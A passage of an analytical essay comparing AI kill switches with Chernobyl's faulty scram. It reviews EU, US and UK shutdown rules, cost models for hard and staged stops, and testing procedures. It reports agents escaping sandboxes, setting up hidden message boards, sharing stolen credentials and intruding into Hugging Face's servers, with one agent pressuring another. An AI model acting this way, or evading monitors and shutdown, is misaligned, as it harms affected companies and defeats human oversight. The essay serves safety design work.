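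The European Union's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". The stop must be available in every operating mode, and releasing the button must allow a restart without triggering one. The directive's successor, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), keeps the requirement. As adopted, the regulation takes over in January 2027, so the directive still governs new machines in December 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), legislators amended the regulation this summer in the same law that changed the EU's rules on AI.

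The directive also requires manufacturers to first remove risks through design as far as possible, then add protection against those that remain, and only then warn users about the rest. The 1984 proposal to limit how many rods RBMK operators withdrew was an instruction to users, the weakest of these remedies. An AI company that only tells customers not to interrupt an agent during an update relies on the same kind of remedy.

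### Laws and bills on stopping AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the closest AI equivalent of the machinery rule. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems to give human overseers a stop button, or something similar, that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The article sets no time limit for reaching that state, and the Act does not define "safe state".

The article does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed most of them a few days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. The postponed rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives Europe's standards committee time to write technical standards, and that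 companies that follow them will be presumed to comply. Those standards could supply the missing definition. Even once the article applies, it will cover only certain uses, such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, so an agent that patches an ordinary company's servers would probably fall outside it.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly, and to have that ability before training began. It would have required them only to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, a weak duty because they could have complied without acting on the risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

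Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system developed using more than $100 million of computing. Each company would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down.

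Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. Among other things, it would have to consider a graduated set of measures: slowing the system, disabling a single capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The department could still leave these things out of its rules.

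After a serious incident, the department could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its activity records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no deadline for the stop, but a company that disobeyed could pay up to $20 million a day, and an appeal would not suspend the order. The bill contains no matching penalty for stopping carelessly, so a company unsure whether it had time for a staged stop would have a strong financial reason to choose a hard one.

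The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposed clause by the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones that would let ministers acquire the power to shut down data centres or widely used AI systems. They could use it when an AI system had helped to compromise important networks and this had created a catastrophic risk. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment, set up secure communication channels and hold regular emergency exercises. They would also have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before restarting.

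The clause sets no time limit and does not require a safe state. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes large-scale disruption to essential services. Closing a data centre could cause such disruption, but ministers would not have to compare that harm with the risk they were acting to prevent. The rule on restarting is stronger than anything in the American bill and would guard against the automatic restarts that can undo a stop.

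The Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) proposed an earlier version in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, with eleven backers from several parties. It placed duties only on data centre operators. Clement-Jones extended them to companies that deploy AI systems on a large scale. This would make a narrower stop more practical, since those companies can often switch off one service without cutting power to everything else in the building.

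| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Speed | Safe state or side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery law | In force | As quickly as possible | No additional risks |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No requirement | Must halt in a safe state |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Prompt | Consider disruption to critical infrastructure |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026 | No deadline for the stop | Rule-makers consider backups and disruption |
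| UK amendment | Tabled in August 2026, opposed by the government | No deadline | No requirement |

Both demands are firm only in the machinery rule. Official advice on agents also tends to favour speed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" rapidly if an agent behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

### Whether a required switch is itself a danger

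Within days of the American bill's introduction, TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the concern that officials could turn off a model that businesses depend on. A switch that can stop thousands of customers' work at once would also be valuable to an attacker, who might only need to forge an order. The British clause's secure channels would reduce that risk, but not the harm from a genuine order given at a bad moment.

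Sponsors of the American and British proposals argue that a switch is needed to prevent harm from runaway systems. Lieu called it "imperative" that the government have clear authority and a process for shutting down rogue models, in a news report republished by his office as *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Clement-Jones described his proposed powers as a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could damage national infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Both remarks support having a switch, but they don't address what would happen to a hospital in the hour after someone used it. The text of the American bill is better on this point because it at least includes backups and infrastructure on the rule-makers' list.

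The British government had a different objection. Its spokesperson said that blocking a model in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), quoting the BBC). In October the government tabled its own clause. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) criticises the clause for giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. Those tests could in principle include tests of stop functions.

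The continuity objection is a better argument about how to write the law than against having one. The US government had no dedicated kill switch in June 2026, but it still forced Anthropic to withdraw two models with almost no notice. A law could make such stops less harmful by requiring backups and setting a notice period for less urgent cases, though one that only punished delay would make them more harmful.

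### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident and how the company now intends to stop its own systems.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. Each worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or with other agents. But the sandboxes could reach a shared server that supplied software packages. The agents found ways to leave each other messages on that server and to send requests through it to the internet.

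OpenAI's staff once interrupted the agents' use of a message board without knowing it. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server. The security team blocked one of the routes the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which wiped the messages. Another team had noticed the board in late May, but the people leading the response did not know it existed. They restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and set up another board.

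| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July | An agent shared 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. |
| 11 July | Agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion. |

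Rebuilding the server was a failed stop rather than a shutdown transient, since nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it made the agents more dangerous. It probably reduced the hazard for a few days, because the agents lost their shared notes, but they still had the same tasks and the same reasons to cheat.

The stop on 19 July was limited in a different way, because ending a run at OpenAI does not by itself end a program on another company's computers or cancel a stolen password. By then the agents had collected passwords from Hugging Face's servers and left programs there. In one message on the board, an agent complained that another agent's programs were reporting back every one to three minutes despite requests to pause. OpenAI's summary does not describe what, if anything, was still running at Hugging Face after the tests stopped.

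It is unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have covered this incident, although the bill's sponsors cited it. The bill excludes events that occur within "red-teaming or other structured testing". ExploitGym was a structured test, but the break-in happened outside it, on another company's servers. The draft on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in, so the drafters cannot have had it in mind.

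### How OpenAI now stops a run

OpenAI has since connected its monitoring to alerts that summon researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. They should therefore pause it even if they are unsure.

The monitoring itself can take up to 30 minutes to raise an alert after detecting something, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), so up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause. That would have been fast enough in July, when OpenAI estimates its current monitoring would have summoned staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An hour's delay may be too long in other cases. During the same incident, an agent that had hesitated to attack Hugging Face went ahead after another agent gave it a six-minute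 deadline.

OpenAI's long-term aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automation would remove most of the delay, but also the person who might notice that an agent was halfway through a database change. The work would have to be safe to interrupt at any moment, or the automatic procedure would need a way to make it safe.

OpenAI is also training its models to stop themselves. Agents rarely gave up on the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken or impossible task and either asking for clarification or stopping safely. This could prevent some emergencies, but only when the agent recognises that it should stop.

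In its account, OpenAI reports no test of the state a pause leaves a system in. For a sandboxed training run, the main harm may just be lost time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. The same 30-minute rule would be riskier for an agent repairing live servers.

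Axios also reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine people's ability to correct or shut them down. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, treats a model's potential to interfere with shutdown as a risk to assess. Both provisions concern whether a model lets people stop it, so an agent could comply perfectly and still leave 15 firewalls open.

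### Choosing between a hard and a staged stop

A simple calculation helps to decide how long a staged stop may take. Suppose a faulty system does damage at a rate of d per minute, and a staged stop takes T minutes. Stopping also causes one-off harm, such as half-finished records: J for a hard stop and j for a staged one. All the amounts are in the same unit, say dollars. The total costs are

hard stop: J

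staged stop: d·T + j

A hard stop is better when d·T is greater than J − j. If T is 10 minutes, J is 5,000 and j is 500, the threshold is

d = (5,000 − 500) / 10 = 450 per minute.

A staged stop costs 1,500 at 100 a minute and 10,500 at 1,000 a minute, while a hard stop costs 5,000 at either rate.

The staged stop may also fail, in which case the operators have to cut the system off anyway after ten minutes. If the chance of that is p, the threshold becomes (1 − p)(J − j)/T. With p at 20%, it falls from 450 to 360 a minute. The less the operators trust the system to carry out the preparation, the lower the threshold at which they should use a hard stop.

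Operators can often combine the two. They might block an agent's access to the internet and payments immediately, then spend ten minutes tidying up the files it was changing. If the block removes 90% of the damage and does no harm itself, the staged stop remains better until the rate of damage without the block reaches 4,500 a minute.

In an emergency, operators usually don't know d. Because the damage done during a staged stop rises in proportion to d, they should compare the threshold with the average of the possible values, not with the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the damage is running at 50 a minute and a 10% chance that it is running at 10,000. The average is 1,045, well above 450, so the hard stop is better, even though it will prove unnecessary nine times in ten. With the same two rates, a 5% chance of the higher one would be enough to justify a hard stop.

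Investigating first may be better still, if it is quick. Suppose that after w minutes the operators learn the true rate and choose the right stop. The expected cost is then

1,045w + 1,400

where 1,400 is the average cost of the stop they go on to choose. Two minutes of investigation brings the total to 3,490, which is less than the 5,000 for an immediate hard stop. The advantage disappears after about three and a half minutes, and at 30 minutes the total is 32,750. A fixed 30-minute window like OpenAI's therefore suits slow or well-contained faults. For a system that could do serious damage within minutes, the same reasoning favours restricting it at once and investigating afterwards.

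The formula doesn't work when the harm can't be reversed or sensibly priced. If a hard stop could kill a patient, or a staged stop could let an agent copy itself beyond anyone's reach, multiplying dollars by minutes is very little help, and the operators first need to rule out the options that could cause such harm. The formula also treats J as fixed, but an agent that is harmless to interrupt at 10:04 may be halfway through a deletion at 10:05.

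Still, J, j and T depend mostly on the stop and on the work it interrupts, so engineers can measure them before an emergency, which is a major advantage over d.

### A test procedure based on the RBMK's failures

Each weakness in how Soviet engineers tested and monitored the emergency shutdown suggests a step for testing an AI stop. The right-hand column uses the earlier example of an agent that opens firewalls to patch servers.

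| Step | The RBMK's failure | For the patching agent |
|---|---|---|
| List the possible states, including degraded ones | Designers had not calculated the effect of steam below half power | Include open firewalls, locked files, a failed monitor and a missing clean-up program |
| Stop from the worst state, not the typical one | Full scrams looked normal because some rods were already partly lowered | Stop it when all 20 servers in a batch have open firewalls |
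| Test the parts of the stop singly and together | Moving all the rods hid a rise that single rods revealed | Kill the agent, revoke its passwords, then do both in each order |
| Measure hazard over time | Instruments recorded too little to follow the surge | Count open firewalls every few seconds until the number settles |
| Define and display when the stop is safe | Operators had no dial for the operating reactivity margin | Show how many firewalls are open and whether the clean-up program works |
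| Repeat after each change | Removing absorbers as fuel burned down strengthened the steam effect | Retest after a new model, tool or permission |

Testing the parts together matters because actions that are safe separately can cause harm together. Killing the agent may be harmless if a clean-up program then closes the firewalls, and revoking the agent's passwords may be harmless if the agent has finished. But if the clean-up program uses the same passwords, doing both can leave the firewalls open. The order matters too, since the program might finish if the passwords are revoked a minute later.

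Stopping at random moments is a poor way to find the worst state. Suppose an hour-long task contains one dangerous two-second interval. A random stop has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of landing in it, so engineers would need roughly 5,400 runs for a 95% chance of hitting it. If the task consists of 200 commands, they could instead stop one run during each command and another just after it. This would take 400 runs and find any danger that lasts from one command to the next. Finding a dangerous interval within a command may take several stops at different points.

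To measure a transient, the engineers also need baseline runs that start from the same conditions but that nobody stops. They should keep recording long enough to catch late effects, such as a scheduled job that fails overnight because it needs a file the agent had locked. They should also decide beforehand how high and how long a rise they will accept, because without a limit a small rise is easy to dismiss, as the 0.03β rise measured at Ignalina was.

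A minor side effect of stopping one agent may also become a serious problem at scale. One interrupted agent that leaves a locked file is a nuisance, but cutting the power to a data centre could leave thousands of locked files for the same few people to clear. Tests therefore need to include many simultaneous stops while the backup services are already busy.

A display of the conditions for a safe stop is useful only if it updates faster than those conditions change. The RBMK's computer could not update that fast. Operators also need an instruction for what to do when a stop is unsafe. RBMK operators had no separate instruction for a margin already far below the 15-rod limit. For the patching agent, the instruction might be to block new work, run the clean-up program, and cut the agent off when the count reaches zero or after five minutes, whichever comes first.

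Engineers should run the first tests on a copy of the system, where a bad result harms nobody. Smaller exercises on the real system should follow, because outside services may respond differently to a copy and staff behave differently when they know it is a drill. The British amendment's emergency exercises could serve this purpose, but as drafted they only have to show that operators can receive and carry out a shutdown order. MPs debated a broader proposal for regulated bodies to test their systems periodically, record the results and give them to regulators on request (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026)). Either kind of exercise would test for a transient if it included measuring what happens after the stop.

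Repeating the tests after each change is probably the hardest step to keep up. A reactor changes over months as its fuel burns down, but an AI company may update a model several times a year, and customers who use it over the internet may not control when they switch. A new version might run its commands in a different order or start helpers that the old one did not, so the previous measurements of J and T would no longer apply. Customers could keep the old version until they have tested the new one, if the company lets them.

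## Does the Chernobyl precedent carry over to AI?

Testing an AI stop mechanism against the RBMK's weaknesses makes sense only if the mechanism can fail in a similar way. Many people have compared AI with Chernobyl, but almost never to discuss whether an AI stop mechanism could fail as the reactor's did.

### Earlier comparisons

Most of these comparisons use Chernobyl to indicate how bad a disaster would have to be before governments acted. In November 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, told the Guardian that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, explains that Hinton had in mind an AI-powered attack on energy supplies that causes a huge brownout and disables power grids or the financial system for a long time, not necessarily a nuclear accident.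 Hinton thought people could recover from it and world leaders would then take notice.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would get leaders to act on AI safety. Gardels reports in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that Russell also quoted the unnamed head of an AI company, who sees such a disaster as the best case. This person expects that without one, governments will stay out until something much larger and perhaps irreversible happens. These predictions are about politics, and they would apply equally if Unit 4 had exploded for a reason unrelated to its control rods.

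The legal consultant Ioannis Sidiropoulos, writing in the Greek newspaper To Vima, compares institutions instead. At Chernobyl, production targets shaped decisions, and information moved unevenly through a rigid hierarchy. Sidiropoulos sees similar pressures in the race to build AI and its data centres, but asserts, without giving reasons, that AI systems do not fail the way reactors do.

A chapter in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), a book that argues against building superhuman AI, comes closest to using the scram effect. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the explosion to four "curses": the speed of nuclear reactions, the narrow margin between a useful reactor and an exploding one, a reaction that amplified itself, and complications in the design, such as the control rods. They do not warn that stopping an AI system could backfire, and conclude that operators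 should shut down any such device the moment its behaviour looks strange.

Their retelling, which they call drastically oversimplified, differs from the Soviet reconstructions. In the book, the descending rods push graphite out through the bottom of the reactor, and the xenon is at the top. In the reconstructions, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and most of the xenon was in the middle. The difference hardly affects the book's lesson, but it matters for stop mechanisms because the column of water was the part of the defect that engineers could remove.

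Nobody seems to have published an argument from the scram effect itself to the design of AI stops, so the one below is a reconstruction.

### An argument from the scram effect

The argument has five premises:

1. A stop acts through several paths, some faster than others.
2. In some states that the system can reach, a fast path raises the hazard.
3. The system is likelier to be in one of those states when someone needs to stop it.
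4. Ordinary tests miss those states.
5. The rise can cross a threshold beyond which the damage is irreversible.

The conclusion is that nobody can assume a stop is safe from every state. One reachable state in which the stop raises the hazard is enough to make that assumption false. The remaining premises explain why people would fail to notice the hazard and why it would matter. A particular stop may still be safe from every state, provided someone has shown that it is.

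### Fast and slow effects

In an RBMK, the graphite displacers needed about three seconds to push out the water below them, while the absorbers took 18 seconds to travel the full distance. Stopping an AI agent also has several effects, which may take different amounts of time. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes an "Agent Kill Switch" sold by MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce. The switch can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account, and it also blocks the credentials the agent needs. The agent may lose its access in moments, but people could need hours to find and repair its half-finished changes.

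A critic could fairly say that the premise is true of almost any action and so tells us very little, and that it is hardly true of a chatbot that only answers questions. It is still useful to engineers, who can use it to list every effect of the stop and how long each one takes. A harmful effect deserves the most attention when it is faster than the protective one.

### States in which a stop does harm

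The patching agent that leaves 15 firewalls open shows how a hard stop can increase the hazard, and engineers could easily build such an agent and observe the effect. It is much less clear how often this happens in practice, because there is little evidence of true shutdown transients in working AI systems. Most of the bug reports Khan collected describe stops that failed or work that ran twice, and nobody has documented a breach or accident caused by the withdrawal of Fable 5.

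The premise holds if stopping does harm in even one reachable state, though, so the rarity of such states doesn't refute it. Good design can make the premise false by removing them. If every change an agent makes belongs to a single database transaction, a hard stop leaves nothing half-finished. After the accident, the RBMK's engineers similarly reset the upper stops so that most rods could no longer reach the position from which inserting them did harm. The premise therefore has to be checked separately for each system.

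### Whether emergencies make those states likelier

The IAEA's advisers pointed out that the RBMK's control rods had jobs that could conflict. Operators used the same rods to adjust power, spread it evenly, and shut the reactor down. When xenon made the power hard to maintain, they withdrew rods to compensate, and so lost shutdown capability just as the reactor was becoming harder to manage. An AI agent could get into a similar position if it responds to obstacles by opening more connections or asking for wider permissions, because the more obstacles it meets, the more it will leave open when someone stops it.

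A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an agent spends 1% of its time in states where a hard stop would do harm. In any given minute, the chance of an alarm is 20% in those states and 0.5% in all others, because the unusual activity that makes a stop risky also attracts attention. The share of alarms that come from the risky states is

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.29.

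A condition that takes up 1% of the agent's time would then account for 29% of its emergency stops. An engineer who tested the stop at random moments would badly underestimate the danger.

Monitoring could also make a stop more likely to come at a safer moment. OpenAI's monitoring reads the agent's written reasoning, so it might raise an alarm during planning, before the agent has started anything that a stop would leave half-finished. Some stops are unrelated to the system's state. The government's order to withdraw Fable 5, for example, arrived on a Friday evening, regardless of what customers' agents were doing.

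Early detection isn't reliable yet, however. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times against each of 40 simulated attacks, and Axios reports that it missed half of them in all ten runs and caught only eight in every run. If a monitor misses the first signs, the stop comes later, when the agent has probably changed more. The premise is plausible for stops that follow a fault in the system but weak for stops with an outside cause. A company could test the premise by recording what each agent was doing whenever someone stopped it.

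### What tests miss

The successful full scrams of RBMKs are good evidence that a system can pass tests and still have a defect. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example from computer security. A program has room for a name of 256 letters, and an attacker enters one of 280. Eight of the extra letters overwrite the part of memory that determines what the computer runs next. A random 280-letter name would almost always just crash the program, since only about one in 18 billion billion contains the exact eight letters the attacker needs.

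Designers may also not know what to test for. The online book supplement *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, which produced an explosion three times as large as expected. The bomb's designers had believed that one of its two forms of lithium would take no part in the reaction.

But Chernobyl fits this premise poorly, because tests found the positive scram effect in 1983. Engineers explained the effect and wrote to each other about it, but failed to calculate the worst case or make the repairs. This supports Sidiropoulos's view that the main lesson is about institutions.

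Perhaps the usual test, a full scram from an ordinary state, missed a problem that an unusual test revealed. If so, a company can avoid assuming that its own product's stop is safe by stopping the agent during and after every command and investigating even small rises in hazard.

### Whether a small rise can run away

Even if everything so far is true, the harm from stopping an AI could be minor. Chernobyl was a catastrophe because more power made more steam, and more steam raised the power again. If the control rods triggered the initial rise in power, this feedback could make it large enough to destroy the reactor within seconds. Most harms from stopping AI have no known feedback of this kind. Fifteen firewalls left open do not cause more to open, and a stalled robotaxi does not usually make the next one stall.

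Suppose that a stop raises the hazard by r and that every rise causes a further one, g times as large. The total is

r + rg + rg² + … = r / (1 − g), as long as g is below 1.

When g is 0.5, the final rise is twice the original, and when g is 0.9, it is ten times the original. Once g reaches 1, the sum has no limit, so the hazard grows until something breaks, runs out or intervenes. An AI stop would closely resemble Chernobyl only if g were near or above 1 and each round happened too quickly for people to interrupt.

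The most plausible candidate is software that spreads by itself. *Can't we just unplug it?* notes that replication produces exponential growth, which people may not notice until it is already rapid, and that they often have to wait for the spreading thing to run out of resources. A stop could start such growth by removing whatever was holding it back. In an invented case, an AI system is defending a company's network against a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The defence keeps the number of infected machines at 10, but without it the number would double every minute. The staff suspect that the AI system is faulty and switch it off. If their backup takes ten minutes to start, the number of infected machines grows to

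10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240.

If the backup takes two minutes, the number is 40. The company can restore the machines from saved copies, but it cannot get back secrets the worm has already sent elsewhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that a runaway reactor tears itself apart before its explosion can grow very large. A worm would lack this limit and could keep spreading until it ran out of vulnerable computers, so the eventual damage would depend on how many there were. None of the reported AI stops has led to anything like this, but it could happen with existing technology if a network depended on one system for its defence.

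Automated trading is a weaker candidate. Suppose a program has bought $1 billion of shares and sold $1 billion of contracts that track the same shares, so that gains on one side cancel losses on the other. If somebody stops it after it has closed out the contracts but before it has sold the shares, a 3% fall in the shares costs the firm $30 million. Selling the shares in a hurry pushes the price down further, and other firms' programs may respond by selling too. Whether g gets near 1 depends on how much of the market the firm makes up. A single firm can be large enough to move prices, as Knight Capital was when it accounted for more than half the trading in 37 stocks. But exchanges can interrupt the process by halting trading, and most of the harm is financial, so money can at least partly make up for it.

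The robotaxi queue in San Francisco grew quickly but probably did not multiply in this way. In the earlier example with 20 remote staff, the backlog grew by 10 cars a minute however many were already waiting. That is serious for an ambulance stuck behind the cars, but adding enough staff would stop the growth.

Some irreversible harm can occur without feedback. The Cruise car injured the woman beneath it within seconds. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how ground controllers lost Viking 1, a probe on the surface of Mars, when they sent it new battery-charging software and accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The antenna turned the wrong way, and they never regained contact. An AI stop could have a similar result if it cancelled the only credentials that let staff reach a system, or erased the only record of what an agent had changed.

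The fifth premise is true in a modest form, because a badly designed stop can do permanent harm to a person or a system. Citing Chernobyl to suggest that switching off an AI system could be disastrous requires a stronger form, in which a small rise grows into a catastrophe before anyone can react. There is no documented example of this in AI.

### Where the comparison fails

AI systems differ from reactors in several ways that affect how safely people can stop them.

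| | RBMK reactor | AI system | Effect on stopping AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the hazard | Power and reactivity | Many kinds of harm with no common unit | Less safe |
| Predicting the effect of a stop | Follows from the rods' dimensions and the neutron distribution | Depends on unfinished work and on other systems | Less safe |
| Rehearsing | Nobody could copy or pause a reactor | Engineers can often copy, pause and rerun the software | Safer |
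| Location | One building | Possibly many data centres | Mostly less safe |
| Anticipation | None | Possible | Either |

Chernobyl and AI differ less in measurement than they appear to. At low power, the Chernobyl operators relied on detectors outside the core, all at mid-height, according to the IAEA's advisers. These detectors could not show how power was distributed between the top and bottom of the core, which determined whether the rods would raise or lower reactivity. Still, everyone agreed on what the detectors ought to measure. A company that stops an AI agent may reduce the risk of a data leak while increasing the risk of wrong invoices, and no instrument combines the two risks into one measure.

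A more serious difference is that nobody can forecast the behaviour of a large AI model nearly as well as Enrico Fermi forecast that of the first reactor in 1942. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes how Fermi announced that radioactivity would climb without levelling off, then had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches. Radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, an increase of about 16,000 times, before he shut the reactor down. However, much of the danger in stopping an AI agent comes from ordinary software around the model, such as a clean-up program that uses the agent's password, and engineers can read that software.

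Engineers can pause and copy software, which is AI's greatest advantage over a reactor. They can reproduce a dangerous moment hundreds of times, which no one could safely do with Unit 4. However, pausing an agent doesn't pause the rest of the world. Pausing it while its firewalls are open leaves the servers as exposed as killing it would.

An AI system that runs in many places is harder to stop completely, because people have to find and deal with each copy. In Axios' words, there is "no single plug to pull". However, a company can stop one region, watch what happens for five minutes and then decide about the others, an option that AZ-5 did not offer. This staged approach suits an ordinary fault much better than a system that is trying to copy itself elsewhere.

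In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, suggested AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation. Refusing authorisation would cut off computing power in many places at once, wherever the chips were. But it would also abruptly stop everything running on them, including any clean-up program, unless the design allowed time to finish work.

An AI system that expects to be stopped might rush its work or try to avoid the stop, but it might also leave its work in good order. Which it does depends largely on training. Today's ordinary agents are probably easier to stop safely than a reactor, on balance, because rehearsal is so valuable and most of the harms develop over minutes or hours, but a capable system that resists being stopped is harder.

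### Whether Chernobyl counts against kill switches

After the Chernobyl accident, the engineers who repaired the RBMKs gave them better rods, faster drives and an additional emergency system. They drew the opposite conclusion from someone who might argue that, because pressing the button set off the explosion, an AI company would be safer without an emergency stop.

The argument also assumes that Unit 4 would have been safe if the operators had left it alone, which nobody has shown. The cooling water was entering the core close to its boiling point, and the IAEA's advisers wrote that running the reactor this way could by itself have led to the same kind of accident. The pumps were also slowing down. The reactor still needed to be shut down, but by a method that did not begin by adding reactivity.

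Leaving a stop switch out of an AI system would not prevent sudden stops either, because power cuts, crashes and government orders all interrupt AI services. A company with no planned way of stopping would face the same half-finished work with less preparation.

There is a better objection, which is aimed at the warning itself. If operators learn that a stop can do harm, they may hesitate, and hesitation costs something in every emergency, including the many in which stopping would have been perfectly safe. Suppose that in 100 emergencies an immediate hard stop would cause a transient in 4, each doing 50 units of harm. That is 200 in total. Now suppose the staff learn of the danger and spend five minutes checking each time, while the fault does 2 units of damage a minute. They avoid all four transients but add

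100 × 5 × 2 = 1,000

units of damage, five times what they save. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than a minute.

Incentives make the problem worse. When an operator stops a service, people see the disruption but not the damage that the stop prevented. A company that loses money during an outage also has a reason to exaggerate the dangers of stopping. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop an AI system designed to evade them. If a system is capable enough to evade control, operators who delay by a few minutes may lose their only chance to stop it, so it would be worth accepting a transient of almost any ordinary size.

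Yudkowsky and Soares advise shutting down at the first strange behaviour. This is a good answer to hesitation, and it is usually right, because a system stopped early has had less time to get into a bad state. But the advice can fail, as Unit 4 shows. At 00:28 on the night of the accident, the power suddenly fell to 30 MW, for reasons the Shteynberg commission could not identify. The commission estimated that pressing AZ-5 was no longer safe by about 00:30. If the estimate is right, a crew following the advice had at most two minutes, and perhaps no time at all, to press it safely, and pressing it a few minutes later could have destroyed the reactor.

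Automatic stops would remove the hesitation. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* argues for mechanisms that trigger by default when a system's integrity is compromised, so that nobody has to detect the threat and react. But such a mechanism would trigger even when the system is in a state that makes stopping dangerous. If staff at Chernobyl had not disabled an automatic shutdown, it might have destroyed the reactor 36 seconds earlier. An automatic stop therefore needs more testing on systems already in a bad state than a manual one does, because nobody will be there to notice that something is wrong.

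Keeping quiet about transients would not end hesitation, because organisations also ignore danger for other reasons. *Could you have stopped Chernobyl?* gives the example of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who warned about faulty seals on the space shuttle Challenger as much as six months before they destroyed it. His warning was ignored for most of that time.

It is more practical to do the checking before an emergency. Staff can have a standing instruction to stop at once, with a short list of exceptions and a display that shows when one applies. In the example above, if the display identified the four bad cases immediately and staff had a safe way to handle each, they would save the 200 units without losing the 1,000. Without the display, stopping immediately in all 100 emergencies would still be better than spending five minutes checking each one.
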